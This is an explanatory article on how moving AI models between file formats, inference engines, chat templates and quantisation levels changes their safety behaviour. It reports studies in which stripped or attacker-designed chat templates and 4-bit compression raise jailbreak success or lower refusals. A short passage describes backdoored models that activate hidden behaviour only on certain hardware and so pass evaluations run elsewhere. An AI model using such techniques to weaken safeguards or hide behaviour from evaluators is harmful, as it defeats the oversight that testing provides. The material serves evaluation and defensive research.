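# Interoperability of AI models as a safety and standards problem

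## What interoperability means for AI models, and the safety question it raises

Interoperability is the ability of two or more systems to exchange information and use it. For AI models, the term covers loading the same model into different software, swapping one supplier's model for another's, letting a model fetch records from a database, and passing tasks between AI programs from different firms. These mostly rely on ordinary computer engineering, such as file formats, network interfaces and message protocols.

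Interoperability is a safety problem partly because people test a model in one software setup and then use it in others. A developer or an outside evaluator sends the model harmful or difficult requests and records its responses. The results describe only the setup that was tested, but other people run the model with their own settings, instructions and tools. When systems are connected, an error or a malicious instruction in one can also reach every system that takes information from it.

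### The parts of a working model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI model as a program that processes inputs to perform tasks such as prediction or generation. An AI system is the whole product, which combines one or more models with other components, such as a chat window. If a shop uses an AI system to answer its customers, the model is the component that produces the reply when a customer asks for a refund on a kettle that arrived broken.

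A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words in numerical form. The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the step until the reply is complete. Training adjusts the model's weights, which are the numbers that determine these probabilities. A large model has billions of weights. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and modify them.

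The weights need other files and software to answer the customer. They come in a set of files called the model artifact, which also contains settings, a tokenizer that turns text into tokens and back, and a chat template. The chat template is a small program that arranges a conversation into the kind of token sequence the developer used in training, with markers that show where the shop's instructions end, where the customer's words begin and where the reply should start. An inference engine, such as vLLM or llama.cpp, loads the files and runs the model. The operator may also apply quantisation, which stores the model's numbers at lower precision to save memory and time. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 cuts the memory for the weights to about a quarter, but the rounding changes the weights and can therefore change the replies.

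Many shops do none of this themselves and instead rent a model through an API (application programming interface), a documented set of requests that one program can send to another. The provider of this hosted endpoint chooses the engine, the precision and the template, and the shop receives only the output.

The shop's program also looks up orders, issues refunds and passes hard cases to an employee. This makes it an agent, a system in which a model plans and takes actions through tools. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds to its definition that an agent does this with little or no human oversight. A scaffold is the software around the model that carries out its tool requests and returns the results.

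Evaluators measure models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. A common safety measure is the refusal rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model declines. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get past a model's safeguards. A high refusal rate on plainly worded requests is weak evidence that a model will resist jailbreaks, so evaluators test for those separately.

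### Replacing the model behind a customer service agent

Suppose the provider doubles its price and the shop looks for another model. People there may ask whether the new one is "compatible", which could mean any of four things.

Interoperability is the ability of systems to exchange information and use what they have exchanged, as defined in ISO/IEC 19941, *Information technology — Cloud computing — Interoperability and portability* (2017). For example, a new AI model interoperates with an order database if an agent using the model can send a query that the database accepts and then use the answer.

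Portability is the ability to move a model or its data to another environment and have it work there. For example, the shop could move an open-weight model's files from its back office to a rented server and run the same model there. ISO/IEC 19941 treats portability and interoperability as separate properties that do not directly depend on each other. A provider's API might connect to every database the shop owns but give the shop no way to export its conversation history or a version of the model it had paid to adapt.

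Compatibility is broader than interoperability. The software quality standard ISO/IEC 25010 (2023) defines it as the ability to exchange information with other products, to work properly while sharing an environment with them, or both. The first ability is interoperability and the second is co-existence. For example, a new model interoperates well but co-exists badly if it answers every query correctly while using so much memory that the product search on the same server becomes very slow.

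The shop needs interchangeability. Electropedia's *interchangeability* (2013), an entry in the IEC's online dictionary, defines this as the ability of one product to replace another and fulfil the same requirements. The definition's usefulness depends on the requirements, and for a customer service agent somebody has to write them down, including which refunds the agent may grant and what should happen when a customer mentions an injury.

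According to the software architecture project arc42, an adapter, a thin layer of code between the agent and the provider, can absorb differences in request formats and log-in methods, but not in capability and behaviour, because engineers tune their prompts and output formats to one particular model. arc42's *Swappable LLM Provider* gives an example requirement for switching models. The company keeps a suite of at least 200 test cases, at least 50 of them critical for safety, compliance or the most valuable tasks. A replacement model must pass every critical case. On each type of task, it must also reach a fixed threshold and score no more than 5 percentage points below the current model. If the new model fails within 14 days of the switch, the company must be able to send traffic back to a working provider within 15 minutes.

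This is a sensible rule for a shop, though fifty cases are not many. If they are a random sample of critical situations, a model that mishandles one in a hundred will pass all fifty about 60% of the time, and a model that mishandles one in twenty will pass about 8% of the time. The suite catches large losses of quality but cannot establish that serious failures are rare, which is one reason for the quick rollback option.

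### The five facets of interoperability

ISO/IEC 19941 divides the interoperability of cloud services into five facets, which also apply well to the shop's agent.

| Facet | What the two sides need | Case from the shop's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Transport | A common way to carry data | The agent's software and the model provider both use HTTPS, the web's encrypted transfer protocol |
| Syntactic | A format that both can decode | Both use JSON, a text format of named fields and values |
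| Semantic data | The same meaning for the data | Both treat the field "amount" as a sum in pence, not pounds |
| Behavioural | A result that matches the expected outcome | The model requests a refund only where the shop's rules allow one |
| Policy | Compliance with the laws, contracts and internal rules on both sides | The provider stores customers' messages only in countries where the shop may lawfully send them |

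The 2017 text is close to being replaced. A final draft of its successor, ISO/IEC's *Cloud computing — Interoperability and portability — Part 1*, has reached the approval phase. *Cloud computing*, a project page of the German standards institute DIN, dates that draft to July 2026.

Two models can agree on transport, syntax and the meaning of data and still behave differently. Suppose the shop refunds broken goods only within 30 days, and the kettle is 45 days old. Given the same instructions, order record and tools, the old model passes the case to an employee, while the new one calls the refund tool after the customer has complained twice. Both calls would pass an interface check, because they arrive over HTTPS in valid JSON with the right order number and, in the second case, the right sum in pence.

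Conventional software has this problem too, and ISO/IEC 19941 warns that the semantic, behavioural and policy facets can be a "significantly bigger challenge than the bits and bytes". Its remedy is a service description, which lists each operation a service offers, with its inputs and outputs. This is nearly enough to determine the behaviour of a service that looks up postcodes. But for a language model, the description gives the output only as "text" or "a call to one of these tools", without specifying which text or which call.

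The same standard also lists the requirements for moving an application from one machine to another, and they fit a model artifact closely. The target machine has to decode the files, execute the instructions, and keep and interpret the metadata, which for a model would include the chat template. The move must also comply with law and policy, so the model's licence has to allow the new use. The application must produce equivalent results on both machines.

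For a language model, "equivalent" needs a number, because the same model can give different answers to the same question on two occasions. Behavioural equivalence therefore means that two deployments of a model give the same distribution of answers, within a stated tolerance. One way to write this down is to let p(y|x) and q(y|x) be the probabilities with which the two deployments give answer y to request x. The distance between them is then

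d(x) = ½ Σ |p(y|x) − q(y|x)|,

where the sum runs over all possible answers. This quantity, the total variation distance, is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two deployments assign to any set of answers. Refusals are one such set. So if d(x) averages at most 0.02 over the requests in a benchmark, the two expected refusal rates on that benchmark differ by at most 2 percentage points. The inference does not run backwards. Two deployments can both refuse 95% of harmful requests and let through entirely different ones, and an attacker who knew about one gap would care a good deal which deployment was in front of them. The bound also covers only the requests in the benchmark.

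Behavioural equivalence is the right test for one model running in two places. When the shop changes to a different model, it does not want the same distribution of answers and may want better ones, so the right test is whether the new model meets the shop's list of requirements.

### Technical and regulatory interoperability

Policy writers also use "interoperability" to describe laws. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025), a report for CEIMIA, a Montreal centre of expertise on AI, distinguishes technical from regulatory interoperability. It defines technical interoperability as the connection between the infrastructures of several systems, services or platforms. This includes protocols such as MCP, which connects AI applications to tools and data, and A2A, which lets agents find one another and hand over tasks. The US standards institute NIST also has an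 initiative on standards for agents. Regulatory interoperability is intentional overlap and consistency between rules, as when several countries write the same international standard into their regulations. It is meant to ease trade, lower barriers for new firms and stop multinational companies from seeking out the most lenient regulator.

Either kind can exist without the other. The shop's agent may connect perfectly to a supplier abroad whose safety paperwork the shop's own country does not recognise. Two governments may accept each other's certificates for products that cannot exchange messages. Faveri and colleagues treat overlap, similarity, harmonisation and interoperability of rules as effectively one concept, that of simplifying the governance landscape. That is too loose for some purposes, because two countries with different rules can still agree to accept the same test report,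 and this may matter more to a developer than similar wording in the statutes.

Both kinds of interoperability matter when a regulator accepts a safety evaluation from another country. The regulator assumes the results hold for the product on its own market, but that product may run at a different precision, behind a different filter or with different tools than the one tested. Agreement between the two countries' legal texts does not remove these differences.

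### When a safety result carries over

There is a strong case for interoperability, partly on safety grounds. Customers who can change supplier need not keep using a model that has become worse, and *The Need for and Pathways to AI Regulatory and Technical Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) argues that closed systems stifle competition and user choice. Common interfaces also let evaluators run the same test on many models and let outsiders check developers' claims. The same interfaces also create risks. A model may behave differently in its new surroundings, and each tool or data source it can reach gives attackers another place to plant instructions. When many products depend on one model or piece of software, a fault in it appears in all of them. Responsibility can also become unclear when one firm's agent acts through another firm's system, and *Closing the Gaps in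 AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) argues that current standards lack adequate rules for delegation, consent and authentication.

Most of these risks raise the question of when a safety result for one configuration also holds for another. Each result applies to a particular configuration of weights, precision, engine, chat template, instructions, scaffold and tools. Bengio and colleagues include a similar limit in their definition of a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe "in a given operational context".

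Running a model inside a scaffold can change its safety scores, and averages can hide how much. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six leading models on four safety benchmarks, first directly through an API and then inside three scaffolds, for a total of 60,112 scored evaluations. With two of the scaffolds, the average score stayed within 2 percentage points of the direct result. The third, map-reduce, splits a question into parts, sends them to separate model calls and merges the answers. It lowered the average by 7.3 points. Scores for individual models changed much more, and in opposite directions. On a benchmark for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them when they are wrong, map-reduce lowered the safety score of Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised that of Llama 4 by 18.8, so no single correction factor would work for both models.

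Some of this movement may come from the measurement rather than the models. The splitting step removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions, so the separate calls received different questions from those in the benchmark. Gringras also found that converting the same items from multiple-choice to open-ended form, and changing the scoring method to match, could shift scores by roughly 5 to 20 points. If a safety score falls between two configurations, the model may be behaving worse, the test may be measuring something else, or both.

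Gringras concludes that safety needs testing in each specific configuration. This is hard to fault in principle, but four engines, five levels of precision and three scaffolds make sixty configurations for a single model, before anyone changes the instructions or adds a tool. Evaluators will not run a full safety evaluation sixty times. They need to know which changes usually leave a result intact, which ones tend to break it, and how to tell the two apart with a quick check.

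## Moving a model between file formats and inference engines

Suppose the shop runs an open-weight model on a rented server. Its staff download the model artifact, choose an inference engine and start it. Before the first customer gets a reply, the software has to load the weights (sometimes after converting them), turn the conversation into tokens, compute a score for every possible next token and pick one. Each of these steps can change the model's behaviour even if nobody has touched the weights. A missing marker in the chat template can double the rate of harmful answers, while differences in rounding usually move a benchmark score by a few points or less.

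### Loading the files

Opening a file of model weights can be as risky as running an unknown program, because PyTorch, the framework in which most developers build their models, long saved weights with pickle, Python's own format for storing objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the stored objects, and these instructions can call functions. An attacker can add a call that downloads malware, and the computer will execute it while loading the file. By default, recent versions of PyTorch let the file call only a restricted set of functions.

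Safetensors, a format from the model-sharing company Hugging Face, has no such instructions. The file begins with a header that lists the name, number type, shape and position of each table of weights, and the rest is raw numbers. Loading the file only copies numbers into memory, which protects the computer. The model itself can still be dangerous, for example if someone trained it to write insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears. Other files in the artifact may run as programs. Some models come with their own Python code, and the chat template is also a program. An engine should run the template in a sandbox, an environment that blocks access to the rest of the machine.

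Model signing protects against tampering. The publisher computes a cryptographic hash of each file (a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes) and signs the list of hashes with a private key. Anyone can then check that the files are the ones the keyholder signed. The signature doesn't show whether the keyholder tested the model or trained it honestly. It also isn't valid for a converted model, because a new format or a lower precision produces different hashes. Whoever converts the model has to sign the new files, and users must then trust the converter as well as the developer.

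### Converting between frameworks

Connecting each of six frameworks for building models directly to each of five programs for running them would take thirty converters. If they all used one common format, eleven would be enough. ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), the best-known common format, describes a model as a graph of mathematical operations taken from a standard list.

The main study of how such conversions fail, *Interoperability in Deep Learning* (Jajal, Kocinare and colleagues, 2024), is more than two years old. It surveyed 92 engineers and found that about 42% used ONNX. Of the 54 who answered a question about problems with it, 59% had run into them, mostly crashes and differences in performance between the original model and the converted one. The study also analysed 200 resolved bug reports, half from the PyTorch converter and half from the one for TensorFlow, another framework.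 About 75% of the defects were in node conversion, the stage that replaces each of the framework's operations with ONNX equivalents. The replacement is often not one for one. For example, PyTorch has a single operation that finds the largest value in each row of a table, but the converted model needs two.

In 56% of the reports the converter crashed, and in 33% it produced a model that was valid in form but computed incorrect results. The incorrect models are worse for safety because they run and may give plausible answers, whereas an engineer notices a crash at once.

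These percentages are shares of reported failures, and conversion failed much less often. When Jajal and colleagues converted 1,605 real models from Hugging Face, 20 (about 1%) behaved differently afterwards. So did 320 (9%) of 3,544 artificial models, which a program had generated to exercise unusual combinations of operations. The test counted any difference of 10⁻⁷ or more in an output value as a change in behaviour. Another testing tool tolerates differences of 10⁻³, and engineers have no settled rule for how much difference is acceptable.

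Language models now often run without ONNX. Engines such as vLLM and llama.cpp mostly have their own hand-written implementation of each model design they support and load the weights into it. This leaves the translation problem to the engines' programmers.

### Arranging the conversation

A model usually still answers fluently when the inference engine applies the wrong chat template or none. But it may refuse requests less often, because its safety training included few or no token sequences in that format.

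Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, a study of how small models lose their safety training when they learn from larger ones. They tested three unmodified models with parts of the template removed. The table gives the attack success rate, which is the percentage of harmful requests in the HarmBench set for which the model produced the harmful content.

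| Model | Full template | Without start and end markers | Without role markers | Request alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.2 | 16.4 | 22.3 | 35.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 11.6 | 15.7 | 17.8 | 14.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 17.7 | 32.4 | 48.8 | 32.1 |

Every removal from the chat template made the model less safe. For Gemma and Qwen, removing only the role markers, which show whether the user or the assistant is speaking, reduced safety more than removing the whole template, so an almost correct template can be worse than none. Budathoki and colleagues suggest that models learn to associate refusal with these structural markers.

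Somewhat larger models show the same effect. In *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety*, Guo, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave three models 700 harmful prompts, first in each model's own template and then in a minimal one. The share of harmful answers rose from 1.7% to 18.6% for Llama-2-7B, from 9.3% to 29.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 2.4% to 6.7% for Gemma-2-9B. With a third template, which the researchers designed the way an attacker might, the share was 49.9% for Gemma but only 0.9% for Llama-2. These differences are too large to be noise, but the exact figures may not apply to current large models, because all six models in the two studies are small and date from 2024 or earlier, and other AI models judged the answers.

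Even the correct template can produce different prompts on different days, because some templates, such as the one for Llama-3.2, normally insert a date. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, found that when their tests ran past midnight, the change of date alone could make outputs differ between machines on up to 37.6% of prompts whose outputs would otherwise have matched. The differences looked like a hardware fault until they held the date constant.

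### Why engines compute different numbers

Two inference engines can produce different outputs from the same weights and prompt because of rounding. The computer keeps only a limited number of digits after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, use the numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 as an example. In BF16, a common 16-bit format, the next number above 1 is 1.0078125, and the machine rounds anything in between to the nearer of the two.

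- Adding the small numbers first gives 0.0043. Adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078125.
- Adding 0.0016 to 1 gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1.

In the 32-bit format FP32, both orders give the same result for these numbers, though for some others they do not.

A language model computes a huge number of such sums for every token, most with thousands of terms. A GPU, the type of chip that runs most large models, splits each sum into parts, computes them in parallel and then combines the results. The order of addition depends on the kernel, the small program that carries out the operation on the chip. Cooper and colleagues explain that software libraries choose different kernels for different chips and calculation sizes. The size depends partly on the batch, the group of requests that the GPU processes together. A customer's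 reply can therefore depend on how many other customers are sending requests at the same time.

Most of these differences have no visible effect, but they matter when two tokens are almost equally likely. In one case from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On a different system setup, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The engine used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, so the two answers diverged at this word. Every later token depends on the earlier ones, so the rest of the answer can be completely different.

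Tokens are most likely to change where the model is undecided. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran the same prompts repeatedly while varying the other requests processed alongside them. Token probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably from run to run, while those near 0 or 1 hardly moved. The pattern was similar across four models and on chips from NVIDIA and Huawei. They did not study refusals, but the result suggests that a model nearly certain to refuse a request will also refuse it on another engine, and that borderline requests are the ones to check. It also means an evaluator can roughly estimate a model's sensitivity from the token probabilities of a single run.

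Long answers give these flips more chances to happen. Yuan and colleagues kept the engine fixed and tested 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. For one reasoning model, which writes out long chains of steps before answering, the standard deviation of accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition was 9.15 percentage points in BF16 and zero in FP32. That benchmark has only 30 questions, so each is worth more than 3 points. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the same model's standard deviation was about 1 point.

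### Comparing five engines

In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) measured how much the inference engine alone affects benchmark results. They ran five open-weight models, with 4 to 30 billion weights each, on vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama, and compared the results with those from Transformers, Hugging Face's standard library for running models. The benchmarks covered school mathematics (GSM8K), graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond), factual questions (SimpleQA Verified) and programming (LiveCodeBench).

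They kept everything else the same: 16-bit weights, one type of GPU, greedy decoding, limits on answer length and one request at a time. They also applied the chat template outside the engine and averaged each result over twelve random seeds.

Besides accuracy, they used two measures of how far an engine departs from the reference. The disagreement rate is the share of questions on which the final answers differ, whether or not either is correct:

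D = (1/N) Σ 1(yᵢ ≠ yᵢ,ref),

where N is the number of questions and the term in the sum is 1 if the answers differ and 0 if they match. The divergence index is the position k of the first token at which the two outputs differ. Dividing k by the length of the longer output gives a score between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the outputs are identical.

The largest gap in accuracy was 16.6 percentage points. DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, a small reasoning model, scored 78.47% on GSM8K in the reference library and 61.87% in Ollama. This was an extreme case. If Ollama's score is excluded, the gap for that model shrinks to 4.9 points. All six scores of the larger Qwen3 30B on the same benchmark differ by at most 0.1 points.

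Accuracy also understates how much a model's answers change. The small DeepSeek model's GSM8K answers differed between Ollama and the reference 27.37% of the time, well above the gap in accuracy, because some changes turned wrong answers into right ones or into other wrong ones. Similarly, a model can have the same refusal rate in two engines but refuse different prompts.

Pape and colleagues ranked the models on four benchmarks in each of five engines and compared each ranking with the one from the reference library. Of the 20 rankings, 19 matched. In the other, two models with close scores on GPQA swapped places, and they were one question apart in that engine. Someone choosing between a clearly stronger and a clearly weaker model can therefore largely ignore the engine, but someone checking whether a model meets a fixed safety threshold has to take it into account.

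There is less evidence on safety. On JailbreakBench, a test of resistance to harmful prompts, the attack success rate for the small DeepSeek model varied by 8.9 points between engines, while Llama 3.1 8B resisted the attacks consistently. The DeepSeek model was already easy to attack, with a success rate of 51.8% in vLLM, so it may well have had many borderline cases where a small change could alter the outcome. Two models are too few to show whether this pattern is general. An attacker might also exploit the differences between engines. Pape and colleagues cite recent security studies in which the numerical quirks of a particular platform activate a hidden behaviour in a model. Such a model could pass every test if the evaluator ran it on a different platform.

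### Correctable defaults and numerical drift

To find the causes, Pape and colleagues changed one feature of an engine at a time and repeated the mathematics and science tests. The largest differences came from default settings. Ollama, and in one case LMDeploy, added an extra token marking the start of a sequence, although the prompt was already complete. Ollama also applied a repetition penalty, which makes the engine less likely to pick tokens that have already appeared. This suits conversation but can spoil a calculation, where the same numbers have to recur.

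| Change to the engine | Engine and model | Benchmark | Accuracy before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove extra start token | Ollama, Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 74.30 → 82.64 |
| Remove extra start token | Ollama, DeepSeek 7B | GSM8K | 61.87 → 69.22 |
| Remove extra start token | LMDeploy, DeepSeek 7B | GSM8K | 73.54 → 78.24 |
| Switch off repetition penalty | Ollama, DeepSeek 7B | GSM8K | 61.87 → 73.54 |
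| Switch off prefix caching | Ollama, DeepSeek 7B | GPQA | 27.27 → 30.81 |
| Switch off prefix caching | llama.cpp, DeepSeek 7B | GPQA | 31.82 → 31.31 |
| Make tie-breaking consistent | LMDeploy, DeepSeek 7B | GPQA | 35.86 → 32.32 |

The rows on start tokens and the repetition penalty concern defaults, which an operator can correct. The other rows concern numerical drift, the accumulation of small rounding differences. Prefix caching saves time by reusing earlier work when a prompt begins like a previous one, but it splits the computation differently, which changes the order of additions. Tie-breaking matters when two tokens have exactly equal scores. PyTorch always picks the token with the lower vocabulary number, while LMDeploy's choice depends on the timing of parallel processes.

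Correcting the defaults usually raised accuracy, often by a lot. Removing a source of drift raised accuracy in some cases and lowered it in others, by at most 3.54 points, or seven of GPQA's 198 questions. Some individual answers changed even where the total score stayed the same.

The researchers did not repeat these experiments on the safety benchmark, so it is unclear whether the 8.9-point spread in jailbreak results came mostly from defaults or from drift. If it came mostly from defaults, operators could remove much of it by checking a few settings, but if it came from drift, they would have to accept the spread or use slower computation.

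### Tool calls that never reach the model

Agents also depend on the engine to handle tool calls. When the shop's software sends a request with a list of available tools, the engine writes the list into the prompt and then has to recognise any tool call in the model's output. Tang and Zheng (2026), in *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model*, sent the same kind of request to four engines, and each handled it differently. Ollama rejected it for Phi-3 and Gemma-3 because a fixed entry in its files marked them as not supporting tools, yet llama.cpp ran the same weights without an error. vLLM rejected the request until the operator switched on two options. SGLang accepted it but by default returned the tool call as ordinary text, which an agent's software may not act on.

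These differences can corrupt a test without anyone noticing. When Ollama rejected a request, the researchers' evaluation harness, the software that presents test items to a model and scores its answers, saved a generic error message as the model's answer. A simple analysis would then give Phi-3 and Gemma-3 a score of 0% for tool use, though neither had run. When the researchers described the tools in the prompt text instead, the 4-billion-weight version of Gemma-3 made a valid call in every turn it completed, although it tended to stop responding after the first turn.

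In a safety test, the same mistake would make a model look safer than it is. If the test asks an agent to transfer stolen money and the engine rejects the request, the harness records no harmful action.

Engines can also force the model to produce a valid call by blocking every token that would break the required format. With this setting, all nine local models produced a valid call in eight out of eight trials. But a model that has to call a tool on every turn cannot stop, and one ran for 869 turns before the researchers stopped it. Such a model presumably could not refuse in words either. Tang and Zheng tested small models on a few tasks, and a later release of Ollama may treat the same models differently, so their scores do not reliably show which model is best at using tools. The finding about rejected requests is more reliable because the rejections recurred on three tasks.

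### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is to make the settings match. An operator can print the exact token sequence each engine builds from the same conversation and compare the two, along with the temperature (which controls how randomly tokens are chosen) and any penalties. This would have exposed the extra start token and the repetition penalty in Ollama. Fixing the versions of the engine and its supporting software, known as pinning, then prevents an update from changing the defaults again. But a pinned engine also gets no security fixes, so the operator will eventually have to update it and should then repeat at least some of the tests.

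Numerical drift takes more computing resources to remove. Computing in FP32 removes most of it, but storing the weights in that format doubles the memory they need. Yuan and colleagues therefore built LayerCast, which stores weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits for each calculation. According to Cooper and colleagues, LayerCast uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and outputs differ on fewer than 3.4% of problems. But it is slow because the chip still has to read 32-bit copies of the weights.

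Batch-invariant kernels add numbers in the same order however many requests the GPU is handling. Cooper and colleagues report that Thinking Machines Lab's batch-invariant kernels slow matrix multiplication by about 20% and can still give different results on different types of GPU. Their own system, ReproFuse, uses the same order on every chip. In their tests, it gave bitwise identical results on three generations of NVIDIA GPU and ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast. It covers only the model's linear layers, which do most of the arithmetic, and leaves the other parts to the inference engine.

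In safety work, repeatable output is most useful for investigating failures. If the shop's agent grants a refund it should have refused, an investigator can replay the conversation and get the same reply. Repeatable output is less useful for predicting how the model will behave on other systems. A deterministic test shows only one of several answers the same weights could give, and customers on other systems may get a different one because of slight differences in rounding. An evaluator who wants to know how the model behaves in general use learns more from repeated runs on two or three engines.

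Many researchers don't report the serving stack, the software and hardware that run the model, although doing so takes almost no effort. Pape and colleagues counted 200 inference engines and identified 9,018 recent conference papers that ran open-weight models. Of the 2,257 that came without code, only 36% named the engine. Pape and colleagues recommend stating the engine and its version, the exact model files and precision, the hardware, the decoding settings and how the template was handled. Tang and Zheng add that a harness should keep error messages separate from the model's answers.

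Pape and colleagues also want evaluators to publish the result for every test item as well as the average. An operator who moves the model to another engine could then rerun a random sample of items and count the outcomes that changed in either direction. If none of 300 items changes, the true disagreement rate for that kind of request is probably below 1%, at 95% confidence.

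## How compressing a model changes its safety behaviour

The rounding in quantisation causes much larger numerical differences than a change of inference engine does, and it can weaken a model's refusals without making its answers to ordinary questions worse. Some 4-bit copies refuse harmful requests as reliably as the original, while others refuse fewer than half as many.

### Rounding numbers to 4 bits

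Four bits can represent 16 different values. A simple method takes a group of numbers, spaces 16 levels evenly between the smallest and the largest, and moves each number to the nearest level. With b bits, the distance between levels is

s = (largest − smallest) / (2ᵇ − 1).

For example, the weights −0.30, −0.07, 0.02, 0.11 and 0.45 span a range of 0.75, so their 16 levels are 0.75 / 15 = 0.05 apart. The computer stores each weight as the number of its nearest level, from 0 to 15, and keeps one starting point and one step size for the whole group. The last column of the table shows the result if the largest weight is 7.20 instead of 0.45, which makes the step 0.5.

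| Original weight | Level stored | Value after rounding | Value after rounding, with an outlier of 7.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | 0 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| −0.07 | 5 | −0.05 | −0.30 |
| 0.02 | 6 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| 0.11 | 8 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.45 (or 7.20) | 15 | 0.45 | 7.20 |

A single outlier sharply reduces the precision of all the weights that share its scale, so real formats give each small group of weights its own scale. NVIDIA's NVFP4 format uses an 8-bit scale for every 16 weights, which brings the total to 4.5 bits per weight. Two other common 4-bit methods, AWQ and GPTQ, run sample text through the model to decide how to round. AWQ protects the weights that matter most for that text, and GPTQ adjusts the remaining weights to make up for each rounding error.

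An operator can also quantise the key-value cache, the model's working memory of the conversation. For every token so far, each layer stores two lists of numbers, the keys and the values, which it uses to process later tokens. The cache grows with the conversation and can take up more memory than the weights.

A format's name does not always show what an operator has compressed. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training models by reinforcement learning, points out that "FP8", an 8-bit format, can refer to the weights, the cache or the arithmetic, and that these are not interchangeable.

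### Why so many people run compressed copies

Developers usually publish open weights at 16 bits. At that precision, a model with 8 billion weights needs 16 GB for the weights alone, which is more memory than many gaming GPUs have. At 4 bits it needs 4 to 5 GB, so volunteers and companies compress popular models and upload the results. Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026), in *Saying, Not Knowing*, counted more than 200,000 builds on Hugging Face in GGUF, llama.cpp's file format for compressed models. Ollama's default download for Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B is a 4-bit copy, so someone who types only the model's name gets different weights from the ones the developer tested.

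Copies with the same nominal precision can also differ. Singh and colleagues asked 27 compressed models to define 429 rare English words and use them in sentences, and builds of the same model from two providers, Ollama and Unsloth, gave different results. They also found that perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts ordinary text, was a poor guide to how much a model had lost. In two of the copies with about 2.6 bits per weight, perplexity rose by 48% and 45%, but the first lost 43.6% of its correct definitions and the second only 3.6%. Another small model could no longer define "dirge" but still misused it in a fluent sentence, "We decided to take a dirge through Europe". These tests cover vocabulary, but safety evaluators face the same difficulty, because a compressed model can lose something important and remain fluent.

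### When refusals fall and quality holds

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) examines whether it is enough to test a compressed model's safety only when its general quality has dropped. It covers 51 combinations of model and precision: six models from four families at up to seven GGUF precision levels, and 11 AWQ and GPTQ checkpoints.

Kadadekar calls a combination a "hidden-danger" row if refusals of harmful requests fall by at least 10 percentage points while quality improves or falls by no more than 2 points. Nine rows qualify, including seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ checkpoints. The table's quality measure is BERTScore, which compares an answer's meaning with that of a reference answer. Q3_K_S and Q2_K are GGUF quantization levels, the first of roughly 3 bits and the second of roughly 2 to 3.

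| Model | Compression | Change in quality (points) | Change in refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.49 | −68.18 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.27 | −61.82 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.21 | −55.45 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.83 | −22.73 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.00 | −20.91 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.46 | −15.91 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Q3_K_S | +0.98 | −13.64 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.26 | −12.27 |
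| Qwen2.5 7B | Q2_K | +2.39 | −12.27 |

An operator who checked only quality would probably approve all nine. The AWQ and GPTQ copies of Qwen2.5 1.5B are less worrying because their quality collapsed along with their safety, so they would fail any quality check.

The number of bits explains little of this. According to an AI judge, Q4_K_M, a GGUF level of between 4 and 5 bits, changed no model's refusal rate by more than 2.73 points, while the largest changes were 56.82 points for AWQ and 51.36 for GPTQ. Some of that gap may come from the software, since GGUF files usually run in different engines from the other two. Kadadekar also combined earlier GGUF results with newer ones.

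The measured losses also depend on how the answers are scored. For Mistral 7B at Q4_K_M, the refusal rate from pattern matching differed from an AI judge's by 65 points. By the judge's scores, no change at Q3_K_S was larger than 8.18 points, which would remove the Llama row at that level from the table. A second AI judge relabelled 11,470 answers and agreed with the first on 89.9% of them, and Kadadekar reports that no row changed category. But no human checked the labels. The largest losses would remain even with considerable scoring error, but those near 10 points are less certain.

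All six models have about 7 billion weights or fewer, and the tests used single questions in English. The study shows that the shortcut can fail badly for small models, but it does not estimate how often it fails for large ones.

### Counting the refusals that flip

Because a refusal rate can hide changes in opposite directions, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, used the conditional flip rate, which is the share of previously refused requests that the model answers after compression:

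F = (requests refused before and answered after) / (requests refused before).

One study tested 11 models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights, compressing the cache and leaving the weights at 16 bits. With a 3-bit cache, Llama-3.1-8B refused 245 of the 320 harmful requests from HarmBench (76.6%), up from 209 (65.3%). The conditional flip rate was 12.0%, so the rise in refusals alone does not show that compression made the model safer.

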